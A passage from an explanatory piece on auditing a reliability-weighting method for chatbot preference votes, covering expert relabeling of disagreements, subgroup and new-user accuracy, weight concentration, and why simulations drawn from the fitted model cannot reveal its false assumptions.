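Only the 80 comparisons on which the methods disagree affect this test. Each comparison has two possible answers, so exactly one method is right whenever they disagree, and experts could measure the gain by labeling only those 80. Expert errors would make the gain harder to detect. If experts were right 90% of the time, they would report an average of 48 corrections and 32 spoiled answers, and z would fall to 1.8.

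Better labels don't guarantee a better chatbot, so the company should also train each version several times and have people who cast none of the original votes compare the results. A reward model trained on those votes shouldn't make the comparison, because it would share their biases. In Cai and Li's simulations, the model that supplied the correct votes also scored the trained chatbots, so the scores are weak evidence of what real people would prefer.

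### Results for minorities and new users

Accuracy can rise on average while falling for a smaller group. Suppose 50 of the 500 comparisons come from speakers of a minority language. Weighting corrects 2 of their answers but makes 12 others wrong, which lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points. On the other 450, it corrects 48 and makes 18 wrong, a gain of 6.7 points, so overall accuracy still rises by 4 points.

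The company should choose the groups before it sees the results and label enough comparisons from each. If it searches through dozens of groups afterwards, some will seem worse off just by chance. On matters of taste, experts from outside a group can't say which answer its members should prefer, so the company could instead ask members who cast none of the original votes to compare the trained chatbots.

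The company should report results for new users separately because their estimates come mostly from the average. It should also check how much of the total weight these users keep. If users with fewer than five votes cast 70% of all votes but had only 20% of the weight, the chatbot would mainly learn the preferences of a few frequent voters, even if the inferred answers were accurate.

### Why simulated users can't replace the audit

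The company can check the method's estimates on simulated users, because it knows their true reliabilities. But if it draws those users from the fitted model, the check can't detect the model's false assumptions, because the simulated users will satisfy all of them.

In the earlier example of three users who follow length and two experts, the Dawid-Skene model estimated an accuracy of nearly 1 for the users who follow length, when the true figure was 0.6, and 0.58 for the experts, when the true figure was 0.9. If the company simulated votes from those estimates and fitted the model again, it would get almost the same estimates back, so the test would appear to succeed even though the estimates were wrong for every user.

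Such simulations can still reveal programming errors or show how many votes the method needs when its assumptions hold. They can also expose a bad model if the company compares the simulated votes with the real ones, for instance by checking how often pairs of users agree. To see how the method fails, the company should simulate users who break its assumptions, such as specialists, people who share a bias, and accounts that lie about one product. This shows how much damage these users could do, but the company needs real votes and outside labels to find out how common such users are.
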